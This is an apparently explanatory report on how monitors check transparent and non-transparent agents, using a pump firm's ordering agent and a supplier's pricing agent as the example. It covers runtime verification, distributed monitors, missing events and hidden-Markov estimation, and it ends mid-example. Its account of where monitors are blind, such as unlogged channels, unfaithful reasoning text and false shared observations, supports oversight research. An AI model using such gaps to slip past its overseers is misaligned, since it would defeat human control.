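# Monitoring transparent and non-transparent agents in one system

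## What makes an agent transparent or non-transparent?

An agent, in computer science, is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a task. A program told to keep a warehouse stocked is an agent if it works out for itself what to buy, when and from whom, while a script that reorders valves every Monday hardly qualifies. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines agency as the degree to which a system acts directly in the world towards long-horizon goals, with little human intervention or instruction on how to reach them. On this account, a bare language model is not yet an agent. It becomes more like one when a developer adds scaffolding, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and planning routines that let it pursue a goal over many calls.

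Many systems run several agents that exchange messages, and the operator has often written only some of them. For example, a firm that makes water pumps might buy its valves from an outside supplier. The firm has built an ordering agent that tracks parts and places orders, and it logs everything that agent receives, stores, writes and does. The supplier runs a pricing agent in front of its sales system. When the ordering agent requests a price for 500 valves, the pricing agent replies with a figure and a delivery date, perhaps over A2A, an open standard for messages between agents. The firm sees nothing of the pricing agent except these replies.

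The firm also runs a monitor, a component that watches the running system and judges or estimates something about it. (A monitor that also recommends or imposes actions is a supervisor.) The monitor works from a trace, the time-ordered record of the events it has seen. One day's trace might run as follows:

- 10:02: the ordering agent asks for a price on 500 valves.
- 10:02: the pricing agent quotes €41 each and promises to hold the price for 24 hours.
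- 15:40: the ordering agent accepts at €41.
- 15:41: the pricing agent declines and quotes €44.

Something changed between the second and fourth lines of the trace, either inside the pricing agent or in its inputs. An agent's internal state is everything inside it that, together with its inputs, determines what it does next. This can include memory, plans, account balances, or a model's activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. If the program uses randomness, state and inputs determine only the probability of each next action. The firm can look up the ordering agent's state at 15:40, but for the pricing agent it has only the four lines of trace.

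### The distinction as a matter of access

In *Regulating Social Exchanges Between Personality-Based Non-transparent Agents* (2006), Dimuro, Costa and colleagues call agents transparent if they allow full external access to their internal states, and non-transparent if they restrict that access. Agents in their model control how much the supervisor can see, so transparency is a way of behaving towards a supervisor, and agents of the same design could be transparent or non-transparent.

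*Interval-Valued Hidden Markov Models for Recognizing Personality Traits in Social Exchanges* (Dimuro, Costa and colleagues, 2008) describes simple agents that perform services for one another and keep account of what they have given and received, a scheme taken from Jean Piaget's theory of social exchange. A non-transparent agent hides two things. One is its personality traits, lasting dispositions such as egoism or tolerance, which the model represents as probabilities of seeking one kind of exchange over another. The other is its internal values, the running balance of investments and satisfactions, which changes with every exchange. The pricing agent has both. Its trait is how hard the supplier has set it to bargain, and its internal value is the number of valves in its records at 15:41.

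With transparent agents the supervisor can always determine the status of the system. With non-transparent ones it has to rely on what the agents report about their debts and credits, and a report is a weaker thing than a reading. The 2008 model includes over-evaluators, which very probably report that they are owed something whatever their true position, and under-evaluators, which lean towards reporting debts. If the pricing agent writes "these are our last 500 valves", that sentence goes into the firm's trace as a piece of behaviour. It may be good evidence about the supplier's stock, but the firm has not thereby looked at the stock. (The group's supervisor estimated the hidden balances from such reports with a hidden Markov model, a probabilistic model in which an unseen state changes step by step and produces the observations.)

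Dimuro and colleagues connect non-transparency with open societies, where new agents may join at any moment and nobody in charge knows their internals. Hewitt and de Jong had earlier argued in *Open Systems* (1982) that applications would grow out of sub-systems developed independently by different parties, because of competition, differing goals and responsibilities, economics or distance. These sub-systems would share only the ability to communicate. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, later defined open societies by three conditions: the members' internal architectures are not publicly known, the members may not share a notion of what is good for the whole, and nobody can predict their behaviour. From the first condition they conclude that an observer has no direct access to an agent's mental state and can only make inferences about it.

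The pricing agent meets all three conditions. "Third-party" and "non-transparent" mean different things, though. A third-party agent is one that another organisation built or runs, and it can become transparent to the firm if that organisation hands over its logs. Conversely, a firm can license a finished agent and run it under its own name without knowing what happens inside it, which makes the agent non-transparent to the firm.

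### Transparent to whom?

Whether an agent is transparent depends on who is monitoring it. The pricing agent is non-transparent to a monitor on the ordering agent's side, but the supplier's engineers can presumably read its memory, and they see only the ordering agent's messages. Woodgate, Collins and colleagues define transparency relative to an observer in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*. An object Y, such as an agent's behaviour, is transparent to an observer B to the degree that B can observe the relevant information X about Y. The degree can therefore differ between observers even when Y is the same. In this report, a transparent agent is one whose internal state a given monitor can read, and a non-transparent agent is one that the monitor knows only by its messages and actions.

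Access to an agent's inputs and outputs depends largely on who runs which part of the system. Chan and colleagues distinguish the deployer, who operates an agent and serves it to users, from the provider of a tool or service that the agent calls. The deployer generally has access to all of the agent's outputs, while the tool provider has access only to those that concern its own service. For example, the provider of a flight-booking service can see the booking but not the hotel search that came before it. The deployer can also access the agent's inputs in principle, but may choose not to collect or store them to respect users' privacy. An agent can therefore be transparent to its deployer in principle even though the deployer's monitor has no record of the inputs to read.

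The definition also includes a degree of transparency, and there have been attempts to make that degree exact. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability* (2024) presents a formal language for stating how transparent a system's behaviour is to an observer, given what the observer can see of states and actions and which strategies the agents follow. The strategies matter because they affect how much an observer can infer from the same kind of observation. If the pricing agent raised its price only when stock ran low, the firm could infer information about its hidden stock level from its public replies. If the agent varied its prices at random, the firm could learn nothing about stock from those replies. The logic comes with a procedure for checking such statements against a model of the system, at least when each agent's choice depends only on the current situation and not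 on its history. But the proven bound on the memory the check needs is a triple exponential in the size of the problem, so the procedure is suited to analysing small models at the design stage, not to running alongside a live system.

### Layers of access to a language-model agent

The internal state of the Piaget-style agents came down to a few traits and balances, and access to it was close to all or nothing. An agent built on a language model has more parts, and an outsider may be able to read some of them and not others. From the outside in, with the view that the pump firm has of each agent:

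| Layer | What a monitor finds there | The firm's view of its ordering agent | The firm's view of the pricing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Text the agent sends to users and other agents | All of it | Replies to the firm only |
| Tool calls | Requests to databases, payment services and other software, with the results | All of them | Only calls on the firm's own systems |
| Prompts and memory | Standing instructions, retrieved documents, notes kept between sessions | All of them | None |
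| Chain of thought | Reasoning text the model writes before it answers or acts | All that the model's vendor returns | None |
| Activations and weights | Numbers computed during a run; numbers fixed in training | Only if the firm runs the model itself | None |

Even the top layer is only partly visible to the firm. The pricing agent also writes to the supplier's other customers, and if it offered one of them the same valves at €39 that morning, the firm's trace would not show it. The firm can also sometimes see part of the second layer. When the pricing agent queries the firm's delivery calendar to plan a shipment, the firm is the tool provider in Chan and colleagues' sense and sees that one call.

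How much of an agent's planning appears as text depends on its scaffolding. AutoGPT, an early framework for building agents, had the model write out its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and then an action. Anyone with the logs can follow much of the agent's deliberation in plain English. A different design might send the model one prompt and get back only an action, leaving any planning in the model's activations.

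The table lists the layers by depth, but access doesn't have to follow that order. A supplier might publish its agent's standing instructions and keep every tool call private. If the firm rents the ordering agent's underlying model from a vendor over the internet, the activations are computed on the vendor's machines and the firm never receives them. The firm would describe this agent as fully logged, yet it is transparent to the firm only at the upper layers and hidden at the lowest. Calling a language-model agent transparent without naming a layer is therefore incomplete, and the layer is often what is in dispute.

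The layers also differ in how well they can explain a change in an agent's output. Weights normally stay fixed while an agent is in use. If the supplier did not swap or retrain its model between 10:02 and 15:41, the weights cannot explain the difference between €41 and €44, and the cause must be the prompt, the memory, some new input or chance. A page of the pricing agent's memory could therefore help the firm explain this change more than a full copy of the model would.

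### Access and understanding

If the firm did obtain the activations, it would have thousands of unlabeled numbers for every word the model processed. An agent's internal state can be readable without being understandable, and how easy it is to understand depends on the kind of agent. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) uses belief-desire-intention agents, an older design in which the program stores explicit statements of its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to. According to the paper, these agents are easy to log because of their declarative form, and concepts like belief are partly self-explanatory. A line in such a log might state explicitly that stock is low. To get similar information from activations, an engineer has to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the numbers, and then measure how often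 the probe is wrong.

Some definitions of transparency include understanding. The IEEE standard P7001, which the same paper adopts, requires that the information be honest, bear on the causes of an action or decision, and reach the stakeholder in a meaningful form. A dump of raw activations would not count as transparency under this definition. Woodgate and colleagues separate transparency from understanding, noting that available information need not be meaningful or usable to the observer who has it. They use "interpretability" for the extent to which information reduces an observer's uncertainty about an object or improves the observer's predictions, and "explainability" for the giving of reasons.

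The narrower sense of transparency, access alone, is more practical for someone designing a monitor, because a contract can require a supplier to open its agent's memory but can't ensure that anyone will understand a neural network. The narrower sense leaves out the standard's requirement of honesty, but honesty matters again when the monitor depends on something the other party chose to write or hand over. For example, any English speaker can follow an agent's chain of thought, but it may not describe what actually produced the action.

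### Three questions a monitor may ask

How much access a monitor needs depends on its purpose. At 15:41, the firm might want to answer three questions about the pricing agent, each requiring more access than the one before.

The agent promised to hold €41 for 24 hours and withdrew the price in under six. Given the trace and a written rule that quotes bind for their stated period, the monitor can decide whether the agent broke the rule without knowing how the agent works. Artikis and colleagues similarly write their specifications about externally observable behaviour, not about how agents reason. "Do not use a customer's past orders to set its price" is also a sensible rule, but it concerns what happens inside the agent, so the four lines of trace cannot show whether the agent kept it.

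A monitor may need to know what state an agent is in. The firm, for example, may care less about the broken promise than about whether the supplier is running out of valves. The trace doesn't record the supplier's stock, so the monitor must either read the supplier's records directly or infer the stock from its behavior. Inference requires a model of how such agents behave when stock is low and when it is not, and enough observations to distinguish the two cases. It gives only a probability, whose accuracy depends on the model.

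Knowing an agent's state may not explain why it acted as it did. Suppose the supplier agrees to show the firm its pricing agent's memory. Two entries are new since the morning: stock has fallen to 600, and this customer has reordered twice in a week and seems pressed for time. The firm now knows much of the agent's state but still can't tell which entry raised the price. One way to find out is to compare what happened with a case that differs in a single respect, which is how counterfactual explanations identify a cause, according to Woodgate and colleagues. Somebody would have to delete the second entry and rerun the agent from the same point, several times if chance affects the result. This requires the ability to alter and rerun the agent, whereas learning its state required only the ability to read it. The firm can run this test on its own ordering agent if it kept the logs and still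 has the same version of the model, but it would have to ask the supplier to test the pricing agent.

The firm often most wants to know why an agent acted as it did. Artikis and colleagues note that members of an open system may fail to follow its rules or may choose not to, and a rule-checker gives the same result in both cases. If a stale price list caused the refusal at 15:41, the firm reports a bug, but it may want another supplier if the agent refused because it had worked out that the firm was in a hurry.

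## What can a monitor check without seeing inside any agent?

Runtime verification checks the trace of a running system against a rule written in a language with an exact meaning. Like testing, it examines what the system actually did. A monitor therefore detects a violation only if the violation occurs in the trace, as Ferrando and Malvone (2024) point out in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*. The pump firm can't infer from a clean trace what the agents might have done in other circumstances. But it doesn't need a model of how the agents work, which it could hardly build for the supplier's pricing agent.

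### From a rule to a verdict

Suppose the firm wants to enforce the rule "no payment before an accepted quote, and one payment per order". It must first choose which events count. At 15:40 the ordering agent accepted the quote of €41, and a minute later the pricing agent declined. If the ordering agent's acceptance alone counted, a payment at 15:41 would comply with the rule even though the two sides had not agreed. The firm therefore defines two events. "Agreed" is a message in which the pricing agent confirms an order at a price the ordering agent has accepted. "Paid" is an instruction to the firm's payment service to pay for an order. Both carry an order number.

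Next, a small program, usually called a sniffer, records the events. It copies each message as it passes, keeps the fields that the rule needs and adds them to the trace. This is easy when messages have fixed fields. But if the pricing agent writes "fine, we can do that" in free text, another component must decide whether this is a confirmation, and its mistakes affect every later step.

The firm then turns the rule into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each event. This rule needs four states, and the monitor keeps a separate copy of the machine for each order number. Every order starts in the "waiting" state.

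| Current state | Next state after "agreed" | Next state after "paid" | Verdict in the current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Payable | Violated | Not yet decided |
| Payable | Payable | Paid | Not yet decided |
| Paid | Paid | Violated | Not yet decided |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Suppose the ordering agent accepts the new price of €44 at 15:50 and the pricing agent confirms at 15:51, which moves the order from "waiting" to "payable". At 16:05 the ordering agent pays €22,000 for the 500 valves, which moves the order to "paid". This trace complies with the rule.

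Suppose the payment service is slow to send a receipt, and the ordering agent sends the same instruction again at 16:07. The second "paid" event moves the order from "paid" to "violated". The monitor can immediately raise an alarm and identify the order and the event that broke the rule. A refund the next morning doesn't change the verdict, because no event can move the order out of the "violated" state.

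The compliant order never reaches the verdict "satisfied", which may seem odd. Ferrando and Malvone define the verdicts by what could still happen. Let σ be the finite trace so far, φ the rule, and u any infinite sequence of further events. The monitor's answer is then:

- satisfied, if σ followed by u satisfies φ for every possible u;
- violated, if σ followed by u violates φ for every possible u;
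- not yet decided, in all other cases.

A second payment for the order could still go out next week, so the monitor cannot give a verdict yet. If the payment service blocked an order number as soon as the firm closed the order, a second payment would be impossible and the monitor could report "satisfied".

It is easy to write a four-state automaton by hand, but longer rules call for a program that derives the automaton from a formula. The usual language is linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (□), "next" (○) and "release" (R) to ordinary logic. For a single order, with one event at each step, the payment rule reads:

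(agreed R ¬paid) ∧ □(paid → ○□¬paid)

The part before the ∧ forbids payment until an agreement occurs, and forever if none does. The part after it forbids a second payment.

Ferrando and Malvone describe a construction by Bauer and colleagues that turns such a formula into a monitor. It starts with two automata that read infinite traces, one for the rule and one for its negation. In each automaton, an algorithm marks the states from which it can still accept some infinite trace. With these marks, the automaton for the rule recognises the finite traces that can still be continued in compliance with the rule, and the automaton for the negation recognises those that can still be continued in violation of it. The algorithm then makes both automata deterministic, so that each event leads to exactly one next state, and combines them to run side by side. The verdict is "violated" when compliance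 is no longer possible, and "satisfied" when a violation is no longer possible. The construction is finished before the system starts, so during operation the monitor only looks up one transition for each event.

### One check for both kinds of agent

The check didn't use the firm's access to its ordering agent. The automaton has transitions for "agreed" and "paid" and none for memory or plans. If the firm replaced that agent with a licensed one it couldn't see into, the same automaton would give the same verdicts on the same events. An automaton for the rule that quotes bind for their stated period would also need the times of the quote, the acceptance and the refusal, which are all in the trace.

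Research on norms relies heavily on monitoring agents without seeing inside them. In multi-agent systems, a norm is an obligation or prohibition that agents can break. Some frameworks let a programmer write norms for agents whose architecture is unknown. The agents act in an environment that the organisation controls, and the monitor judges the changes they make there.

Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that agents monitor one another's actions for violations. They design incentives for this monitoring in scrip, a currency internal to the system. The fees agents pay to use the system's services fund the incentives, so the system itself does not bear the cost.

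### Rules for whole conversations

The payment rule involves two kinds of event, but a complete purchasing protocol might have a dozen kinds of message, with choices, repetitions and many conversations running at once. Trace expressions are a notation for such protocols. In the version that Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi (2017) use in *Decentralizing MAS Monitoring with DecAMon*, a colon puts one event before the rest of the protocol and a dot joins two protocols end to end. The sign ∨ gives a choice between two protocols, ∧ requires a trace to fit both, and a vertical bar lets two protocols interleave in any way that preserves the order within each. The empty trace is written ε. An expression can refer to itself, which allows loops.

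Suppose the supplier confirms an order once and the firm then pays at most once. The protocol is:

agreed : (paid : ε ∨ ε)

The expression also serves as the monitor's state. After the event "agreed", it becomes (paid : ε ∨ ε), and after a payment it becomes ε. Since ε allows no further event, a second payment is a violation. The firm can cover a thousand orders at once by joining a thousand copies of the expression with vertical bars, each with its own order number. The notation is more expressive than linear temporal logic with three verdicts, according to earlier work that Ferrando and colleagues cite. It can describe patterns that require counting, such as n orders followed by n deliveries and then n invoices, for any n.

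*RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Ferrando and colleagues, 2022) uses a language descended from trace expressions to monitor a system that helps hospital staff allocate beds. Staff talk to a chatbot in ordinary language, and the agents behind it validate proposed allocations, compute better ones and query the hospital's database. RV4JaCa adds a sniffer that observes every message between the agents. Another component records each message's sender, receiver, type and content, and sends the record to a separate monitor. If the monitor detects a violation, a dedicated agent can warn the agents involved so they can try to recover.

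The developers wrote two rules for this system. The first applies when staff ask it to validate an allocation and receive a result that needs a decision. They must respond to the result before changing the subject, for example by allocating the beds, declining or asking for an optimised plan. The second rule requires an agent that receives a question to answer it before the conversation moves on. This rule uses variables instead of agents' names. The variables record who asked whom, and the answer must go from the second agent back to the first, so nobody has to rewrite the rule for new agents. But the published version requires the answer to be the next event, so a harmless question from a third agent in between would count as a violation. A busy system would need a rule that lets conversations interleave.

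A single monitor applies the rule about changing the subject to participants with very different internals. The agents run on JaCaMo, a platform for belief-desire-intention agents, so a developer can log their stated beliefs and plans. No one has access to the human user's beliefs and plans, but the monitor checks the user's messages against the rule in the same way as any others. It depends on a language service that first classifies what the user wants. Engelmann and colleagues report "promising preliminary results" from their case study, but no detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay, so the study doesn't establish how well the monitor works in practice. They leave checks on the agents' state of mind to future work, and those checks would cover only agents that expose it.

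### Splitting the work between monitors

A single monitor that reads every message can become a bottleneck as a system grows. If the system spans several companies, there may be no single place where a monitor could read them all. An alternative is to give each agent its own monitor that checks the part of the protocol involving that agent.

Ferrando and colleagues explain why this can fail with an example about two PhD students, Alice and Carol. If their experiments go well, Alice will ask their supervisor, Dave, for a meeting. Otherwise, Carol will ask their colleague Bob. Only one of these messages should be sent. If both are, no individual monitor detects a violation, because the protocol allows each message on its own. A similar problem arises if Carol must wait for Alice to submit a paper to a conference before telling Dave about it. No individual monitor records both events, so none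 can check their order.

The DecAMon algorithm searches a protocol for critical points. A critical point is a pair of events with no agent in common, where the protocol either allows only one of the two or requires them in a particular order. For each pair, the algorithm places one agent from each event under the same monitor. In the meeting example, a monitor shared by Alice and Carol, or one shared by Bob and Dave, would be enough. Ferrando and colleagues prove that the resulting monitors detect a violation at a critical point exactly when a central monitor would.

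The algorithm was tested on eleven protocols, three of which allowed a separate monitor for every agent. For ten of the eleven, the program listed the groupings in less than a third of a second. The remaining protocol had 5,632 groupings and took about two minutes, although a version of the program that stops at the first grouping took 9 milliseconds. These figures show that planning the monitors is fast enough for small protocols, but they don't measure how quickly the monitors would catch violations among live agents.

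The pump firm can also use the idea of a critical point to work out whether it needs the supplier's help. The agreement is a message from the pricing agent to the ordering agent, and the payment is a message from the ordering agent to the payment service. Since the ordering agent takes part in both, its monitor can check the payment rule on its own. But to check that the supplier's shipping agent never calls a carrier before the firm's bank has cleared the payment, the firm would need access to messages at the supplier or the carrier, however much it knew about its own agents. The bank reports clearance to the firm and the shipping agent calls the carrier, so no participant takes part in both events.

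Even a simple exchange may need a shared monitor if the rule treats sending and receiving as separate events, because a monitor at the receiving end can't verify by itself that the named sender sent the message. Ferrando and colleagues note that assumptions about security or network reliability can relax this requirement.

### Events missing from the trace

So far, the monitor has recorded every relevant event, at least between the agents it covers. But it can miss events that happen elsewhere. If an accountant pays for an order on the bank's website after the ordering agent has already paid, the firm has paid twice and the monitor reports nothing. If a manager agrees a price over the phone and the ordering agent then pays, the monitor wrongly reports a payment without an agreement.

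Standard runtime verification can raise false alarms because the monitor treats any fact absent from the trace as false, as Ferrando and Malvone explain. In their simulation, a rover inspecting a nuclear facility must not return to base if there is no gamma radiation. If it returns and the trace contains no gamma reading, a standard monitor reports a violation, even though a broken sensor could have produced the same trace. Their alternative represents "known to be true" and "known to be false" separately, so a fact can also be unknown.

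Missing events can also hide violations. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) gives an example in which three robots serve six offices under a norm that forbids them to enter an occupied one. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. Two robots enter an occupied office through corridors without cameras, and the monitor detects no violation. One remedy is to install more cameras. Another is to limit the norm to what the cameras can see, but a narrower norm can permit what the original was meant to forbid. If the pump firm limited its rule to payments through its own payment service, for example, the rule would no longer forbid a duplicate payment by bank transfer. Criado and Such instead have the monitor infer unseen moves from the ones it has recorded, which means it must estimate what happened rather than only check rules.

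Monitors can also share what they observe. *Runtime Verification with Rational Multi-Monitors*, by Catta, Ferrando and Malvone, describes a smart home with three monitors, each connected to different devices. One must check that the coffee machine is running whenever the tenants are awake and in the bathroom, but it has no data from the machine. In one trace, the machine is running as required, but a standard monitor still reports a violation.

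Their own monitors have six possible verdicts. Besides "satisfied", "violated" and "not yet decided", a monitor can report that missing information has made the rule undecidable. It can also report that a violation is no longer possible but satisfaction is uncertain, or that it can no longer confirm satisfaction but a violation is uncertain. In the coffee example, it gives this last verdict, which is less informative than a definite answer but not wrong. The monitors can then send each other observations the other lacks, within a limit on how much they can communicate.

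Catta and colleagues compared these monitors with standard ones on 10,000 randomly generated formulas. The monitors that traded observations reached a defined verdict on 9,020, against 5,760 for the standard monitors. Random formulas may not resemble the rules a company would write, so the gain could be quite different in practice. A proof also shows that whenever one of the trading monitors returns "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with the complete trace would return the same verdict. But the proof assumes that the shared observations are true. That is a reasonable assumption for two monitors in one house, but a supplier that has broken a rule might well send the pump firm a false observation.

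### Rules that one trace cannot settle

For some rules, the verdict stays "not yet decided" however long the trace becomes, even if the monitor records everything. One such rule is "every order is eventually delivered". If valves ordered in March have not arrived by June, they could still arrive in July, so the monitor can't report a violation. If every order so far has arrived, the firm could still place another that never arrives, so the monitor can't report satisfaction.

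Monitorability concerns whether a monitor can ever reach a verdict on a rule. Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb give two general cases in *If At First You Don't Succeed*. If a rule says that something must always hold, a monitor can reach the verdict "violated" but never "satisfied". If a rule says that something must keep happening again and again forever, a monitor can't reach either verdict.

A deadline makes violations of the delivery rule detectable. If the firm requires delivery within 14 days, the monitor can report a violation when the fourteenth day ends without one. Its trace must include clock events, because a missed delivery produces no message. The deadline is also stricter than the old rule, which required delivery only "eventually", so a delivery on day 16 would now be a violation. A firm that needs valves to build its pumps will probably prefer the deadline anyway.

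Many secrecy rules can't be checked against a single trace, because they require an outsider's view to stay the same whatever the secret is. An example is the rule that the pricing agent must not use a customer's past orders to set its price. Whether the agent follows this rule depends on what it would have quoted if the order history had been different and everything else had stayed the same. For a deterministic agent, this means that any two traces that agree on all the inputs it is allowed to use must also agree on its quotes. Rules that compare traces in this way are called hyperproperties.

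The firm could look for a violation by requesting 500 valves twice at the same moment, once under its own name and once through a newly registered buyer. If the prices differ, order history is one possible explanation. To prove a violation, the firm would have to know that all the permitted inputs, including stock and any credit terms, were the same and that the agent doesn't choose its prices partly at random. If the prices match, this pair of traces contains no violation, but another pair might.

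Achilleos and colleagues study a related case, where a rule concerns what a system is able to do at a given point. In their example, a server must not be able to close a connection if it can also receive a query. One run that starts with a query shows only half of the violation, but two runs from the same starting state, one beginning with a query and the other with a close, prove it. Proving a violation is harder if the two options arise only after an earlier step, because that step could have led to a different state in each run, and neither state might have both options. The two runs then prove a violation only if the earlier step is known to always lead to the same state. Achilleos and colleagues identify which rules a monitor can check over several runs, and they derive bounds on the number of runs from the structure of the rule.

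The method needs a system that starts in the same state each time. The firm can arrange this for its own ordering agent by restoring a saved copy of the agent's memory and inputs before each run. It can only send the pricing agent another request, and by then that agent's memory may already contain the previous one.

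## How can a monitor estimate a state it cannot see?

The pump firm can't restart the pricing agent from a saved state, but it receives the agent's replies every day. If some condition inside the agent makes certain replies more likely, the replies are evidence about that condition, and a monitor can use them to estimate the probability that the condition holds.

Suppose the firm suspects that a fault caused the refusal at 15:41, perhaps because the pricing agent is reading from the wrong table in the supplier's database. The supplier publishes a price list, so the firm's monitor compares each quote with the list and records a match or a mismatch. A single mismatch proves little, because a sound agent also departs from the list occasionally, for example to add a surcharge for a rush order. A faulty agent does so more often, so the monitor has to consider a series of results and allow for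 the agent breaking down or being repaired between quotes.

### The hidden Markov model

The hidden Markov model suits this problem. Baum and colleagues developed it in the 1960s at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton, as Jurafsky and Martin recount in *Hidden Markov Models* (2026), a textbook chapter. It has four parts, shown here with invented figures for the pricing agent:

- **States.** At each reply the agent is either sound or faulty.
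- **Starting distribution.** At the first reply the agent is faulty with probability 0.1 and sound with probability 0.9.
- **Transition probabilities.** Between one reply and the next, a faulty agent stays faulty with probability 0.9, and a sound one turns faulty with probability 0.05.
- **Observation probabilities.** A reply mismatches the price list with probability 0.6 if the agent is faulty and 0.1 if it is sound.

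The model also makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the next state depends only on the current state, so a fault that has lasted a month is no more likely to end before the next reply than one that began this morning. The second is that each observation depends only on the state at that moment. This could easily be false for an agent with a memory. If the pricing agent copies its last quote from its notes, one error produces two mismatches, and the monitor counts the second as new evidence.

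The monitor updates its estimate in two steps, a procedure known as filtering. Let pₜ(j) be the probability that the agent is in state j, given the first t observations. Let a(i, j) be the probability of moving from state i to state j, and b(j, o) the probability of observation o in state j. The monitor first predicts the state at the next reply:

qₜ(j) = Σᵢ pₜ₋₁(i) · a(i, j)

It then reweights each state by how likely that state made the actual observation oₜ, and divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1:

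pₜ(j) = qₜ(j) · b(j, oₜ) / Σₖ qₜ(k) · b(k, oₜ)

There is nothing to predict from at the first reply, so q₁ is the starting distribution.

### Three replies from the pricing agent

Suppose the first two replies mismatch the price list and the third matches it. After the first reply, the weight of "faulty" is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and the weight of "sound" is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The probability that the agent is faulty is therefore 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.40.

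Before the second reply, the monitor allows for a repair or a new fault: 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.39. It then reweights this figure as before.

| Reply | Probability of faulty before the reply | Observation | Probability of faulty after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | Mismatch | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.39 | Mismatch | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.72 | Match | 0.54 |

The size of each jump depends on the ratio of the reply's probability from a faulty agent to its probability from a sound one. A mismatch is six times as likely from a faulty agent, so it multiplies the odds of a fault by six. A match multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44. Cancelling one mismatch takes more than two matches, so the estimate is still above one half after the third reply.

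Suppose the fault affects only the delivery dates that the agent promises, so that a faulty agent mismatches the price list with probability 0.1, just as an agent without the fault does. Each observation is then equally likely in both states, so the reweighting step changes nothing. Whatever the three replies are, the estimate goes from 0.10 to 0.135 to 0.165, only because the transition probabilities allow for new faults and repairs. Over a long run it settles at one third, where new faults and repairs balance.

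The firm could collect a million quotes without learning anything about this fault. The monitor would still produce a figure, and an operator who read "0.33" couldn't tell that no evidence supported it. Before trusting such a monitor, the firm should check that the monitor's observation probabilities differ between the states. If they don't, the firm needs to record something else, in this case whether the valves arrive on the promised date.

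### The forward, Viterbi and Baum-Welch algorithms

The forward algorithm computes the joint probability of the observations so far and each possible current state. Dividing each of these probabilities by their sum gives the filtered estimates in the table. The sum is the probability the model assigns to the whole sequence, about 0.024 for the three replies, and the firm can use it to compare rival models of the same agent.

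The algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the paths the hidden state could have taken. With two states and 30 replies there are over a billion paths, but the algorithm doesn't compute each path separately. It keeps one running sum per state, so the work grows with the number of replies times the square of the number of states. In this example, that is about 120 small steps.

The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable path. It works through the replies in the same way, but at each step it keeps only the most probable path into each state instead of summing over all paths. Given the three replies, the most probable path for the pricing agent is faulty, faulty, faulty, with probability about 0.49. The second most probable path, in which the agent is sound throughout, has probability about 0.31.

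The best path has the agent faulty at the first reply, although the filter put the probability of a fault there at only 0.40. The filter's estimate was based on one mismatch, while the path is based on all three replies. A backward pass over the later observations can correct the earlier estimates, and here it raises the 0.40 to 0.63. A live alarm has to use the filtered estimate, but someone who later wants to know which orders a fault affected should use the corrected one.

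The Baum-Welch algorithm learns the model's probabilities from observations alone. If the supplier shared a repair log, the firm would know the agent's state at each reply and could count how often a faulty agent mismatched. Without the log, the algorithm starts with a guess at the probabilities and uses it to estimate how often the agent was in each state and how often it moved between them. It then calculates better probabilities from these expected counts, and repeats both steps until the probabilities stop changing.

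According to Jurafsky and Martin, the starting guess matters a great deal in practice, and in speech recognition people often set the model's structure by hand. The algorithm also doesn't ensure that one of the states means "faulty". If the supplier adds surcharges at weekends, the two learned states might represent weekdays and weekends instead.

### States learned from language-model agents

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, fitted hidden Markov models to two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each model answered a long series of test questions in one continuous conversation, so earlier questions and answers stayed in its context. One conversation covered reading comprehension and the other programming. The observations were each task's type and whether the model answered correctly. The hidden state was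 whatever condition of the conversation made success more or less likely.

To decide how many states to use, the researchers fitted models with one state, two states and so on to the first 70% of each conversation, and compared how well each model predicted the remaining 30%. If the one-state model had predicted best, that would have meant that including a hidden state added nothing. Models with several states predicted better for Claude's reading tasks and GPT-5.2's programming tasks, although each additional state helped less.

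This is some evidence that an outsider can track shifts in a language model's reliability during a conversation using only its results. But the conversations were artificial, with one test set following another, and the states were unlabelled. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues interpret each state by its success rate and how long it tends to last. These measures can show that a conversation has entered a period of low reliability, but not what caused it.

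Other traces record a choice of action rather than a success or failure. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) recovers a finite-state machine from the steps that language-model agents take, using between 6 and 42 kinds of action. On tau2-bench, a set of test tasks for conversational agents, a single machine fitted the traces of four chat models. The tools, tasks and prompts seemed to shape the machine more than the choice of model did. The machine's states may therefore help a monitor track an agent's progress through a task or flag a run that is going wrong, but they may reveal little about which model the agent uses.

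A monitor doesn't need to model hidden states if it can observe everything relevant. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) monitors household agents and self-driving cars with an ordinary Markov chain, whose states are visible. Experts choose yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and each combination of conditions is a state. The program counts how often one state follows another in past traces. In one example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off then turned it on in 31 of 184 cases. The monitor uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and it intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

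In the driving tests, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that raised no false alarms. In the household tests, prompting the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of the tasks it completed without a monitor. The method would work on a non-transparent agent because it makes no assumption about how the agent chooses its actions. However, the monitor must be able to see the stove, and the pump firm cannot see the supplier's stock.

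### Reconstructing unseen actions

A monitor can also use elimination, without probabilities, to work out what it missed. Criado and Such do this in their example of three robots that must not enter an occupied office. Robots R1, R2 and R3 start in offices A, D and E, and every robot moves at every step. In the first step, the cameras show only R1, moving from A to B.

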